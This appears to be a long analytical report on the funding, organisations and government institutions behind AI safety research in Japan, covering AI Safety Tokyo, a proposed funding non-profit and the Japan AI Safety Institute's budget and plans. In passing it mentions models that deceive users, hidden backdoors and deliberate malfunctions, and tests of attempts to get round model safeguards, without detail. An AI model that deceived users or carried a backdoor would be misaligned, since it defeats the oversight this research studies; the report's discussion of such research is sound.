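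EA funders also pay people to organise groups. Rogers, the founder of AI Safety Tokyo, looked up the rates in early 2024. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then the movement's largest funder, offered some organisers of university groups $60,000 to $95,000 a year. The Centre for Effective Altruism had paid organisers of other groups $60,000 to $90,000, plus at least $20,000 for expenses, but was no longer taking applications.

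### Effective altruism in Japan

EA Japan, which Luis Costigan founded according to AI Safety 東京, has worked on a small scale. In its invitation to a *Discussion Group* meeting in Tokyo, EA Japan asked people to read an essay on empathy in English or Japanese beforehand, and warned that the group might have to split up by language. Anneke Pogarell worked on EA community building in Japan with a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism while studying for a doctorate, according to TEAMWORK, a venue that hosted a talk by Pogarell.

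The movement's annual survey gives a rough idea of how few followers it has in Japan. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024* that 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain and 7.0% in Germany. About 20% lived outside the United States and Europe, including 8.7% in Canada and Australia and about 7% in low- and middle-income countries. This leaves roughly 4% for the remaining rich countries outside Europe, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel and New Zealand. The survey had about 1,850 respondents, according to Ballan in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, so these countries had about 80 between them.

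Germany had about 130 respondents. At the same rate per person, Japan would have had about 190, more than twice as many as all these countries together. The survey is voluntary, and an energetic local organiser can raise a small country's total. It may also miss people who follow the movement only in Japanese. But these errors would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

EA Japan has tried to reach people who read only Japanese. EA Forum's *Effective altruism in Japanese* lists about 90 posts, nearly all of them translations that EA Japan published in the summer of 2023 and in July 2024. Their topics include global health, animal welfare, careers, forecasting and threats to humanity's survival. Seven are mainly about AI, including a career guide for safety researchers and an essay on why modern deep learning could make alignment hard. EA Japan published all seven within two days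 in August 2023. It also translated a few rationalist essays, including one arguing that beliefs should predict something. Most of the posts have three votes or fewer, and only two drew comments. These counts are a poor measure of readership, since most users of the forum read English and didn't need a translation.

By early 2024 Masayuki Nagai of EA Japan was also hosting an online study group on alignment in Japanese, according to AI Safety Tokyo. The group was a forerunner of sorts to ALIGN's July 2024 course, which Takahashi called the first in Japanese.

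### The advice to wait

Some people in EA thought the movement should not hurry into languages like Japanese. A writer at 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, advised waiting longest with Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic. The writer mainly worried that first impressions would be hard to correct. Many English speakers still believed that 80,000 Hours was mostly about earning money to give away, years after it had begun telling them otherwise. Translation could also add new mistakes. For example, an early Chinese name for effective altruism had implied great self-sacrifice and sounded like a political ideology. The English material was also going out of date, so translators would be spreading views that the movement had already changed.

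The writer recommended starting with personal contact, arguing that a handful of committed people would be worth more than thousands who knew vaguely of EA. Organisers should find a few people who understood both EA and the local culture, build a community of around 100, and test written material on them before publishing it.

This was sensible for a movement that could wait, but it harmed AI safety if graduates in Tokyo never heard the argument. The writer later regretted not stressing that expansion into new languages was very important, and favoured building a capable native-language team and then investing heavily in it. EA Japan did not follow the advice to hold back its translations, and there is no evidence that the advice led any funder to refuse to support Japan. Japan got a large batch of translations and a grant to someone who was also doing a doctorate, but not the heavily funded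 team that the writer favoured.

### A reading group without a payroll

Rogers started AI Safety Tokyo alone, without that investment. Rogers had a master's degree in computing and mathematics, four years' experience as a machine-learning engineer and good Japanese, but says that being in Tokyo mattered more than these skills because it allowed Rogers to knock on people's doors and invite them to lunch. Visa problems kept Rogers from seeking funding at the start, so Rogers worked without pay and personally covered the group's costs.

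The 47 seminars in the first year each drew four to 13 people, with an average of seven. Some independent researchers dropped in while passing through Tokyo. The guest speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays did much to create the rationalist community, so the group evidently had good connections abroad. It also had local connections, with members including Costigan, Nagai and Harold Godsoe, who chairs Tokyo's rationalist group.

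By 2025 AI Safety Tokyo had reached about 100 people, but its core had hardly grown. Average attendance was still seven, and the group counted 13 regulars. About 60% of the first year's participants had come back at least once, but only 16 of the next 54 newcomers (about 30%) did. The comparison is a little unfair to the later newcomers, who had fewer chances to return because the seminars had become monthly. With a short-lived partner, the group also ran 14 seminars on generative AI for business people, which reached another 31 people but covered less of the technical material.

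In early 2024 Rogers tried to get paid for the first year's work through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. Rogers offered an "impact certificate", which lets a buyer pay for good work already done in the hope that a larger donor will later buy the certificate for more. Rogers valued the year at $60,000, in line with what EA funders paid organisers elsewhere, but put only 1% of the certificate up for sale, so selling all of that share at the same valuation would have raised about $600.

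One backer offered to meet the minimum, and two others pledged $50 and $5. Several commenters admired the group but thought the valuation too high for an investor to make a profit. Rogers admitted knowing little about how the site worked. An organiser who shared an office with an experienced grantee would probably have heard this criticism before posting the offer.

Open Philanthropy listed AI Safety Tokyo as an example of the kind of work it would like to fund, but never funded it. The group doesn't report whether it applied for funding. When Rogers moved back to Britain in late 2024, other volunteers took over.

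### From Tokyo to Oxford

The group's largest project was the Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS), which it organised with Noeon Research, Rogers's employer. The first one, in April 2024, brought 105 people to Tokyo for two days. Its eighteen talks covered subjects from interpretability to artificial life, and speakers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety organisations. According to AI Safety Tokyo, Noeon and Reaktor Japan, a software company, sponsored the conference, and EA Japan helped with translation. Koskinen works at Reaktor as an engineer, so at least some of the money came from companies that employed the group's members.

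Of the 68 people who answered a survey after the conference, 26 said they were new to AI safety. About 45% of attendees reported meeting someone they could do research with. But only about 20% of attendees were native Japanese speakers, which seriously limited the conference as a way of recruiting Japanese researchers. Most attendees lived in Japan but were not Japanese nationals, although foreigners make up just a few per cent of the country's population. The organisers had translated the website and press releases and written to many Japanese universities, but they could not afford simultaneous interpretation.

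The 2025 conference was much shorter. Technical AI Safety Conference's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025* describes a single afternoon in April with two workshops. Ryota Kanai led one on AI consciousness, and Adam Gleave, of the American non-profit FAR.AI, led the other on the risks of advanced AI. The room had 120 seats, but the event page lists 169 attendees, which is most likely the number who registered. There was evidently still interest in Tokyo.

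In May 2026 the conference moved to Oxford. The venue had room for 300 people, according to the Technical AI Safety Conference's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*. Noeon ran the conference with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group. MATS sponsored it, and a local AI safety group provided volunteers. None of the eight main speakers came from an institution in Japan. Rogers chaired a panel for Noeon.

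Koskinen takes the move as a sign that the conference was good enough for Oxford and that Tokyo had no funded community to keep it. That may be right, but a simpler contributing cause is that the conference's founder now lived in Britain and Noeon had a British company. After Rogers left, AI Safety Tokyo was still looking for sponsors and collaborators for a 2026 conference. Oxford could supply both, along with volunteers from an existing group.

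### Why the grants did not arrive

During 2026, people close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications. The only ones to succeed were tiny requests for venue fees. Koskinen asked people why applications failed or why they had not applied, and lists the five most common reasons, starting with the most prominent:

1. It takes too long. Winning a grant from a Western funder can take 50 to 200 hours in total, spread over months.
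2. The odds look poor. People expect to need ten or more applications just to find out whether anyone is interested.
3. People don't know the funders. Many have heard only of Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund, and some don't know that foreign funding exists.
4. The plan is too vague, often because the applicant is still a volunteer and has had no time to work it out.
5. The applicant cannot take the money, because of visa, tax or banking rules, and no Japanese organisation exists to receive it for them.

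Koskinen does not say how many people each reason applied to, but a well-connected EA community would help with most of the reasons. A friend who has won a grant can explain which funder to approach and what a convincing plan looks like, which saves time and improves the odds of getting funded. Advice cannot change the conditions of a visa, however, and Rogers's early visa problem shows that such legal obstacles are real.

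The applications are weaker evidence than they appear. If 20 of them were serious requests and each had a 10% chance of success, roughly what the talk of "ten or more applications" implies, all 20 would still fail about 12% of the time. At a 5% chance each, all would fail 36% of the time. The odds were probably low, but 20 failures can't show how low, especially if several came from the same project. They also can't show that Japanese applicants do worse than others. Koskinen writes of funding becoming "less scarce" in future, so applicants in other countries may be failing too.

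To deal with these problems, Koskinen and others are setting up a Japanese non-profit that would apply to foreign funders and pass the money on. If 20 people each apply to five funders, they write 100 applications. If they each apply once to the non-profit, which then applies to the five funders, the total falls to 25. At the estimated 50 to 200 hours per person, 20 people seeking grants separately could spend 1,000 to 4,000 hours, or between six months and two years of one person's full-time work.

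The new body would also understand applicants better than a funder in California could, and it could receive money that some individuals can't. But if the five funders turned it down, all the applicants would miss out at once, whereas some applying separately might have persuaded one of the funders. The body would also be choosing between people its founders know well, and Koskinen runs one of the groups asking for money.

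Its budget looks tight. Koskinen expects overheads of less than 2% if it raises $2.1 million and about 6% if it raises $426,000. In the second case, overheads would be about $26,000, which is less than half the cost of one employee by Koskinen's estimate. That person, or volunteers, would have to write the foreign applications, judge the local ones, keep the accounts and report to donors.

### From 2.5 jobs to 44

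Koskinen calls the $2.1 million the effective funding gap for 2027, meaning the difference between the budgets Japanese groups expect and the budgets with which they would achieve the most. Koskinen estimates that filling the gap could raise the number of paid jobs from 2.5 to 44 full-time equivalents. About 35 of the jobs would be for researchers and 10 for other staff.

The figures are slightly inconsistent. An increase of 41.5 jobs for $2.1 million works out at about $51,000 each. But Koskinen puts the cost of a mid-career researcher at $60,000, which is a $40,000 salary plus 50% for taxes, insurance and administration. At that cost, the money would pay for only 35 more people.

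| Assumption | Cost per person | Extra people for $2.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost implied by the projection | $51,000 | 41.5 |
| Koskinen's estimate for a mid-career researcher | $60,000 | 35 |
| The same, plus 10% for computing, rooms and events | $66,000 | 32 |
| The same estimate, without the 10%, if a dollar bought 140 yen instead of about 162 | $70,000 | 30 |

The projection could still be right if many of the jobs went to junior people, or if the extra costs were closer to 27% of salary than 50%. At 50%, the average salary would be about 5.5 million yen, a million less than the average pay Koskinen quotes for researchers. Organisers might accept that, since even the executives of Japanese non-profits earn only about $39,000 a year on average, but an engineer with a permanent job at a large company would be less likely to. There is still a case for the money, because thirty new jobs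 would transform a field that has two or three.

Finding the people could be harder than paying them. Koskinen's list has at most about 60 unpaid researchers, and well over half of them would have to be good enough, available and willing for the plan to work. Most of the groups have never had an employee, so they would also have to learn to manage staff very quickly. The plan would multiply the payroll by about 18 in one year, and Koskinen expects growth of at least 25% a year after that. By comparison, the field worldwide took three years to nearly triple.

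Forty-four jobs would also be more than twice the 10 to 19 that Japan would need to match its share of machine learning. This may be deliberate, since Koskinen thinks Japan could become Asia's largest AI safety hub, but donors would need a reason to favour Japan beyond correcting a shortfall.

The main reason given is low cost. Koskinen calculates that employing a researcher in the United States costs at least 1.8 to 2.3 times as much as in Japan. The comparison is a little odd, because the Japanese figure is an average for researchers in all subjects, while the American one is for people starting out at AI safety organisations. Japanese engineers who could get a job at a well-paid startup might cost more than average. But the Japanese figure is for mid-career people, so comparing researchers at the same career stage could make Japan look even cheaper.

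If donations fell short, Koskinen would cut the two research grants first, because a mix of smaller projects would make better use of what Japan offers. The $426,000 minimum is meant to remove bottlenecks at the groups and would pay for seven people at $60,000 each. Partial funding could therefore leave Japan with more events, courses and administrators but few new research jobs. Koskinen says the plan would probably change if only the minimum came in, and thinks it would work best with $1.5 million to $3.2 million.

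### Is it really the money?

A year before Koskinen's appeal, Rogers had described the problem differently. AI Safety Tokyo wrote in a 2025 update that it "lacks more for people with time and energy" than for money, but added that money could buy people's time. With a full-time employee, the group could run residential courses or manage research projects.

Together, the two sentences are close to Koskinen's view. Volunteers with day jobs are short of time because nobody pays them for this work. But the sentences also suggest that money for a full-time post would not be enough without the right person to fill it. That person would have to understand the research, speak Japanese, get on with professors and want to live in Tokyo on a modest salary. The group had once had someone like that, who had since gone back to Britain.

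The engineer who replied to Koskinen disagreed more sharply. *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* argues that Japan has no strategy for the field, and that until it has one, more money "won't change anything at all". On this view, a country without its own leading models can't compete with American salaries or computing budgets, so Japan should pick a neglected problem that suits it, as Singapore has done with the testing of AI systems. It should also keep up with changes in research and argue its case at international meetings. This would give talented people a reason to come, whereas a low cost of living won't persuade them to leave a job if nobody can explain what they would be doing in Japan five years later.

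The Philippines is one of the engineer's examples. In July 2026 a working group of its House of Representatives considering an AI law heard from Safe AI Philippines, which proposed a technical institute for auditing AI and protection for whistleblowers. A graduate of the organisation's governance course, working as a legislative researcher, had helped put the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" into the congressional record for the first time.

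This is impressive for a young group in a country with far less money than Japan. But the engineer doesn't say how Safe AI Philippines pays its staff, so the example doesn't show that strategy comes before funding. If a donor paid for salaries early on, it would support Koskinen. Getting a hearing from legislators is also different from employing researchers, because volunteers can do it but can't run two years of experiments.

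Much of the disagreement arises because the engineer and Koskinen are looking at different institutions. The engineer's startup works for the government, and most of the post is about what the government should decide. Koskinen is trying to fund non-profit groups. Shiba AI Lab does not have to wait for the Cabinet Office to choose a national specialism before hiring someone to study how models deceive their users. The work its members have presented at conferences is at least some evidence that they would do useful research if they were paid.

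The engineer's objection does apply to the appeal to donors. Koskinen offers them cheap researchers, a country that values caution, and a government that others see as neutral between the United States and China, but is much less clear about what the 35 researchers would study. A donor comparing this with a proposal from London would want to know, and Koskinen's own list of reasons for failure includes vague plans. A better plan takes time to write, and the engineer is drafting one alongside a main job, teaching and research.

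### Recruits or money?

Before 2023, Japan's small EA community probably held AI safety back mainly by limiting recruits. Rogers could find nobody else in Japan who wanted to make a career of AI safety, and in a larger EA community a few such people would already have met. Recruiting students is still difficult, and the organisers of TARA Tokyo's course told Koskinen that they had too few English-speaking student groups to recruit from. The small share of native Japanese speakers at the 2024 conference suggests a wider recruitment problem.

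Since then, people in Japan have joined the field without much help from EA. ChatGPT gave people a reason to worry about AI, the machine-learning conferences accepted papers on safety, and ALIGN offered discussion in Japanese. EA did contribute, since the engineer who replied to Koskinen shares many of its views and has taken almost every BlueDot course. But Japan now has dozens of people doing this research unpaid and only a tiny EA community, so a large EA community is not necessary to produce such researchers.

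Nothing has replaced EA as a source of salaries, though AI Safety Tokyo had hoped something would. In early 2024 it described ALIGN as a new "Japan-native funding organization", but two years later ALIGN had almost no money for its own work. Japanese companies paid for conferences and hired a few individuals. Anyone who wanted to do independent research on catastrophic AI risk still had to get money from a few funders abroad.

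Those funders have supported projects in Japan when the applicant was already part of their network. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the 2023 alignment conference, whose organisers included London-based Conjecture. The Centre for Effective Altruism paid for community building. MATS helped fund the Technical AI Safety Conference once it was held in Oxford. These cases fit the idea that connections matter, but there are only three, and in each the funder may simply have liked the project.

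Meeting funders is not enough, however. According to a comment on AI Safety Tokyo's proposal, two people with money to distribute through Manifund planned to attend the 2024 conference in Tokyo. One was the MATS physicist, who by the middle of the year had spent only about $41,000 of the $250,000 available for 2024. The physicist then gave a talk to ALIGN and suggested, among other things, opening an office in Japan where safety researchers could work and meet. In August 2026, Koskinen reported that people were still working on a hub in Tokyo.

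The weak EA presence in Japan now seems to hold research back mainly by limiting funding, but it is hard to say how much without knowing how often similar applicants succeed elsewhere. The large EA funders could settle this by publishing their acceptance rates by country. If Japanese applicants do as well as others with similar experience, the problem is a worldwide shortage of grants and a lack of other employers in Japan. If they do much worse, the planned non-profit would be worth trying even at a fraction of the size Koskinen wants, since one or two funded researchers with good results would give the next applicant someone to consult.

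## The Japan AI Safety Institute and its public money

Salaries could come from the Japanese government as well as from foreign donors. The government has funded AI safety work through J-AISI since 2024, and its 2025 supplementary budget gave the institute more than 25 times what Koskinen is asking donors for. According to Koskinen, none of this money has reached the independent groups that work on catastrophic risk.

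### An institute inside another agency

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, ordered J-AISI's creation in December 2023, a month after Britain hosted the first AI safety summit. The institute opened in February 2024. Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which answers to the industry ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, including those for defence and agriculture, along with IPA and four research bodies, including RIKEN and NICT. According to a slide presentation, J-AISI (2026), a council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy for the institute, and a steering committee under the executive director assesses its projects.

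J-AISI has limited freedom to choose its subjects. It explains in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) that ministries give it policies and directives, and that its research follows from them. It also complains that its many layers of governance make it hard to respond flexibly and quickly. The institute calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members work under different rules for handling information.

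Akiko Murakami has been J-AISI's executive director since April 2024 while remaining an executive at the insurance group Sompo, and became Sompo's chief data officer a year later. Murakami spent two decades at IBM Japan before joining Sompo in 2021, according to *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて* ("Global trends in AI safety and the AI Safety Institute") (Murakami, 2025). Koskinen writes that several of J-AISI's leaders have similar outside jobs, which leave them short of time and could create conflicts of interest, but gives no example of a decision that such a conflict influenced.

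### 31 staff and 8.8 billion yen

Koskinen's figures for J-AISI match those in the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* ("Draft direction for strengthening AISI") of April 2026. The institute had 31 staff, but some also had posts at IPA or RIKEN, so its full-time equivalent must have been lower. Its supplementary budget rose 23-fold, from 380 million yen in the 2024 financial year to 8.8 billion in 2025.

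A supplementary budget is extra money that parliament approves during the year, and it may not be repeated. In December 2025, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) asked for a stable yearly grant as well. Without one, J-AISI can't safely promise long-term jobs, even if it can fund a lot of work in a single year.

The same paper compares J-AISI with its British and American counterparts.

| Institute | Staff | Money |
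|---|---|---|
| Japan | 31, some of them part-time | 380 million yen (2024 supplementary budget) |
| Britain | about 200, of whom 90 are specialists | about 20 billion yen (initial budget) |
| United States | about 30 in 2024 | about 1.5 billion yen (2024) |

The Cabinet Office blames J-AISI's weaknesses on a lack of people and money. The American institute's record suggests that this is only part of the explanation. With about 30 people, it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. But it had about four times J-AISI's money, and both companies were American.

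The government now wants a much bigger institute. In December 2025 the LDP proposed 60 staff as a first step, and on the same day Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for about 200, as in Britain. The roadmap in the April paper sets targets of 60 staff by the end of the 2026 financial year and 100 by the end of 2028, but gives no date for reaching 200.

Most of the 8.8 billion yen seems to be for projects. The Cabinet Office lists tests of what AI systems write in Japanese, safety guidelines for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), a study of how to test frontier models before their release, and research on robots that work alongside people. J-AISI will pay AIST, a national industrial research institute, to do the robot research.

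Koskinen estimates that a mid-career researcher costs 9.75 million yen a year. At that rate, sixty would cost about 585 million yen a year, and 8.8 billion yen could pay for them for 15 years. Computing and test facilities are expensive too, but the budget is large enough to employ many more researchers than J-AISI has.

### Guides, standards and diplomacy

J-AISI defines AI safety as a state in which safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency reduce AI's risks to society, including physical, psychological and economic risks. This definition could cover mass harm, but it mostly describes trustworthy machine learning. The institute's publications also deal mostly with trustworthy machine learning.

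| Work | Purpose | Connection to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Guides to evaluation and red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses | Help companies test their own AI systems | Indirect: some of the methods could also reveal dangerous abilities |
| Open-source evaluation tool, September 2025 | Lets companies run tests based on the guides | Indirect |
| List of known attacks on AI systems, and a guide to handling incidents | Help companies protect their systems and limit damage | Indirect |
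| Data-quality guidebook and guides for chief AI officers | Improve companies' data and management | Very little |
| International standards, and working groups on robotics and healthcare | Support certification and safe use in particular industries | Mostly little, though robots can injure people |
| Joint testing with other countries' institutes | Improves and compares evaluation methods | Some |
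| Agreement with Anthropic, October 2025 | Shares evaluation methods and develops tools to measure models' abilities and risks | Potentially direct |

J-AISI sees its practical focus as a strength. It describes its three roles as supporting the government, acting as a hub for AI safety in Japan and helping build international agreement. It argues in its annual report that users find safety advice easier to follow when it also covers how to use AI, which partly explains its guides for managers. More than 30 organisations have joined its industry working groups, and about ten companies are helping improve its evaluation tool. This work is useful to a hospital buying an AI system, but it wouldn't show whether a new model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon.

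Koskinen is more critical, calling the activities "generally a nice thing for someone to work on" but saying he or she doesn't think they make much difference to how well AI turns out for humanity. This criticism comes from a funding appeal for rival groups, so it may be biased, but the table gives it some support.

Koskinen credits J-AISI with establishing Japan as a neutral party in AI safety diplomacy, and thinks some of its work could eventually help the United States and China cooperate. J-AISI belongs to a ten-member network of government institutes, where it has led work on joint testing. In October 2026 it held its first technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart. Thirty people attended over two days, according to Akinai's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* ("Japanese and Korean AI safety bodies hold first joint technical meeting", 2026).

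This diplomacy may do more to reduce catastrophic risk than J-AISI's guides do. Countries that wanted to limit dangerous AI would need tests that they all trusted, and the network is working on some of the methods for such tests. But a few officials can do much of this work, so it creates few research jobs.

### No frontier-model evaluation yet

As of December 2026, J-AISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of a frontier model. Koskinen reported in August that it had published none, and there has been no news of one since.

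In its April paper, the Cabinet Office judged that J-AISI lacked the research staff and facilities to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, while other countries' institutes were testing frontier models before release. J-AISI had released under its own name a dataset made by the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and a tool for detecting harmful output that it had paid NEC and others to build. It was not checking models for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to manipulate opinion.

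The paper also discussed giving the Cabinet Office joint control of J-AISI, so Cabinet Office officials had a reason to stress the institute's faults. But J-AISI's own report confirms the main point, since it lists in-house evaluation among the abilities the institute still has to develop.

In September 2025, J-AISI released the "AI safety evaluation environment", a kit that companies can use to check their own products. A separate environment, now under construction, is meant to let J-AISI test other developers' models. The startup of the engineer who replied to Koskinen is helping to build it, and the engineer describes a longer-term plan for safely testing models as capable as Claude Mythos, an advanced model from Anthropic.

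According to the roadmap, J-AISI will first build this environment, then test whether models can help people make chemical or biological weapons and whether they produce deepfakes or infringe copyright. The tests for help with weapons are research on catastrophic risk. J-AISI also intends to check new products from companies that have signed cooperation agreements, starting with language models, then agents and robots. The roadmap also shows artificial general intelligence arriving, apparently by the 2028 financial year, when J-AISI hopes to have 100 staff.

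The institute seems to be reorganising for this work. In March 2026 it had six teams, none named for evaluation. By July it had three, and one was an "Evaluation & Research Team". If a quarter of a 60-person institute worked on dangerous abilities, that would be 15 people. Japan would then be within its expected range of 10 to 19 full-time researchers, even if the volunteer groups still had no money.

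NICT is developing a separate evaluation system. In October 2026 it announced a partnership with Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet to put the system into use. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す* (2026) ("Platform to keep checking generative AI with 'borderline questions' aims to start next financial year") reports that the system will test models continuously and automatically, which could uncover problems that a fixed set of questions would miss. The system will address catastrophic risk only if its borderline questions cover dangers such as nerve gas, and not just insults.

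### Who can J-AISI pay?

J-AISI has no grant programme. It will use part of the new money to commission work from private companies and similar organisations, according to the industry ministry's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) ("Fundamentally strengthening the AI Safety Institute"). The Cabinet Office transfers this money to the industry ministry, which passes it to J-AISI through IPA.

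The ministry has already decided what it wants to buy by March 2027: at least one guide to using AI agents, one tool for checking their risks, three datasets for training and testing models, one evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. The tests will cover bias, false information, leaks of private data, security and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Some of this could help researchers who study dangerous models, but the ministry's stated aim is to increase private investment in AI by making companies more confident about using it.

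The industry ministry listed higher private investment as the result it wanted, which supports one of Koskinen's strongest criticisms. Koskinen writes that the ministry and IPA want an environment that encourages investment in more capable AI, and that this limits what J-AISI can do. Koskinen has an interest in saying so, but the ministry had no such reason to list that result.

A commission also suits companies better than independent researchers. J-AISI asks for a product by a fixed date, and a company with accountants and engineers can promise one. A researcher studying whether models deceive their users may not know after six months if their idea will work. A grant could more easily allow for this uncertainty.

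Koskinen writes that public accounting rules also require so much paperwork for each payment or partnership that J-AISI tends to avoid small ones. People in Koskinen's community have tried to get money from the institute without success, and for now the two sides mostly hold events together. The $2.1 million that Koskinen wants for the whole community would be about 4% of the 8.8 billion yen.

A government institute can fund outside researchers. The Cabinet Office's paper describes the Alignment Project, an international fund of about 3 billion yen that the British and Canadian institutes announced in July 2025. It supports research on keeping advanced AI under control and in line with human values. J-AISI's new budget is nearly three times the size of that fund. A Japanese version could give grants to universities or to the non-profit that Koskinen and others are setting up.

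Elsewhere in the government, most public money for AI goes to developing it. The Cabinet Office's summary of the 2025 AI budget lists 178 billion yen for AI innovation and 600 million for safety and security. The Office's later budget sheet, from December 2025, lists 360.5 billion for developing AI and 24 billion for governance. The 24 billion includes J-AISI, work against online misinformation, and help for South-East Asian governments with their AI rules. The categories differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but safety's share has clearly grown.

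Some of the public money for safety pays for research at other institutions. For 2026 the education ministry requested about 2.8 billion yen for research on the transparency and reliability of generative models, according to a summary of that year's budget requests. The stated subject is trustworthy machine learning, though research on transparency may also help people detect deception by showing how a model reaches its answers. Established institutions such as NII are better placed than a volunteer group to win the money. Koskinen describes the industry ministry's main research schemes as designed for companies and consortia.

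The design of public funding can therefore explain why the state's money created so few independent jobs in this field. Unlike short university contracts, this design affects catastrophic risk research more than image recognition, which companies and ministries already want. It can't explain why the field was tiny in early 2023, because Britain had no government institute then either. Britain's opened only three months before J-AISI, after private donors had been paying for research in Britain and the United States for years.

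### Staff on loan

Secondment, a temporary transfer after which an employee returns, also affects what J-AISI studies. Much of its secretariat is on loan from companies and ministries, according to Koskinen. In February 2026 the government began asking ministries for 13 more people, each for one or two years. The Cabinet Office had the following jobs in mind:

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Safety guidelines for healthcare, robotics, finance and education, plus data quality and certification | 5 |
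| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Planning, accounts, personnel and relations with companies | 3 |
| Relations with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Surveys of how people use AI | 1 |

Only the three security posts have an obvious connection to catastrophic risk. The others could free specialists from paperwork, which would help if Koskinen is right that many employees are overwhelmed by it. Filling all 13 posts would bring J-AISI to about 44 people, and it would need another 16 to reach 60. It is looking for AI engineers, especially researchers, for those remaining places.

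For the employee, secondment works much like a guaranteed leave of absence, so Japan already has a safe way for company employees to enter this work. They can use it only if their employer agrees to send them and J-AISI has a suitable post.

But short secondments are a poor way to build expertise. Someone who arrives knowing little about AI safety might spend six months learning, do a year of useful work and then leave. Koskinen claims that many staff who come through traditional government channels know little about AI safety and aren't interested in it. This is a sweeping judgement based on conversations with people in and around the institute, and engineers on loan from AI companies may be different.

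J-AISI has trouble recruiting permanent staff because of limits on civil servants' pay and a worldwide shortage of AI specialists, according to its annual report. The LDP has proposed letting the institute pay experts more than other civil servants earn. According to the Cabinet Office, Britain's institute has hired professors and former employees of Google and OpenAI.

J-AISI also plans to use Japan's security-clearance system as it takes on more sensitive work. Requiring clearances is sensible for tests involving biological weapons, but might make it harder to employ the foreign researchers who do much of Japan's independent safety work.

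### The AI Promotion Act and two Basic Plans

Parliament passed Japan's AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect in September. The Act's main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. Businesses have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, and officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise the companies responsible. But the Act contains no penalties, and J-AISI can test a company's model before release only if the company agrees.

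J-AISI is meant to give technical help with these investigations. The Cabinet Office's examples of problems to investigate are deepfakes, breaches of intellectual property and discrimination in education or hiring. These already affect people in Japan, so it makes sense for a new law to start with them, but investigating them won't train many people to study the loss of human control over AI.

The Act also required the government to write an AI Basic Plan, and the cabinet approved the first on 23 December 2025. In it, the government promised to double J-AISI's staff immediately and have the institute carry out technical evaluations of AI models. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), a law firm, summarises the plan's other priorities as wider use of AI, a stronger domestic industry and retraining for workers.

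Six months later the government decided the plan was out of date. In June 2026 it published a revised draft that highlighted the growing risk of cyberattacks using AI. Officials had Claude Mythos in mind, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) reported that the cabinet approved the new plan on 14 July.

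The revision gives J-AISI a mandate closer to catastrophic risk research. Under the version of the plan that went to the government's AI headquarters in July, the institute is to "actively" evaluate highly capable models to prevent threats to national security, and to collect information on models' hacking abilities and test them. Ministries are to recruit technical specialists for J-AISI and find ways to turn its results into policy. The government promises to keep reviewing the AI Act as models become more capable, so stronger rules are possible, but the plan doesn't commit it to any.

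The plan lists chains of failures, unclear responsibility, lost jobs and autonomous cyberattacks among the dangers of AI agents. It separately asks the police and other bodies to prepare for terrorists who use AI, including those seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It does not describe the danger of an AI system escaping human control. J-AISI could therefore hire people to study how criminals might misuse a model and still have nobody working on alignment.

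Claude Mythos seems to have changed official priorities faster than Japan's safety groups had. It can find and exploit software weaknesses, a kind of problem that the cybersecurity office and the defence ministry already know how to think about. This fits Harold Godsoe's view that concrete risks persuade Japanese audiences better than abstract ones, although officials in most countries would probably react the same way.

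The new plan offers less to researchers outside government. It includes support for networks and communities that bring together companies, universities and officials working on AI, and a group such as ALIGN might be able to apply for some of it. But the government's stated aim for this measure is to train people to use AI in the workplace.

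## Sakana AI, Noetra and the lack of a frontier lab

J-AISI hopes to test frontier models, but their developers are all abroad. Another possible explanation for Japan's small field, then, is that the country has no company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which would have brought safety research with it.

A frontier lab could enlarge the field by paying safety researchers out of its sales or its investors' money, so they don't have to apply for grants. It can also let them study models before anyone outside sees them, with more computing power than a university could afford. Some of these researchers may later leave and start their own groups. A local lab might also make a distant risk a domestic concern, because politicians and journalists would have to ask what a company in their own country was building.

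Unlike short university contracts or lifetime employment, the lack of a frontier lab should hold back catastrophic risk research more than most other AI research. Researchers can study image recognition or fairness with small models, but some dangerous abilities appear only in the most capable ones. Without a lab, Japan would also have people interested in this research but nobody to employ them, which is roughly what Koskinen found.

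### What Sakana AI builds

Sakana AI opened in Tokyo in July 2023 and is the closest thing Japan has to a frontier lab. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, estimated that Sakana had about 157 staff in June 2026. One founder, David Ha, used to lead Google Brain's research team in Tokyo. Another, Llion Jones, helped write the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

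Sakana chose not to compete on model size. According to SpaceDaily, Ha told the news agency AFP that most AI companies were "building a gigantic model" and that a new company doing the same had little chance of success, especially in Japan. Japan is short of the resources needed to run large data centres.

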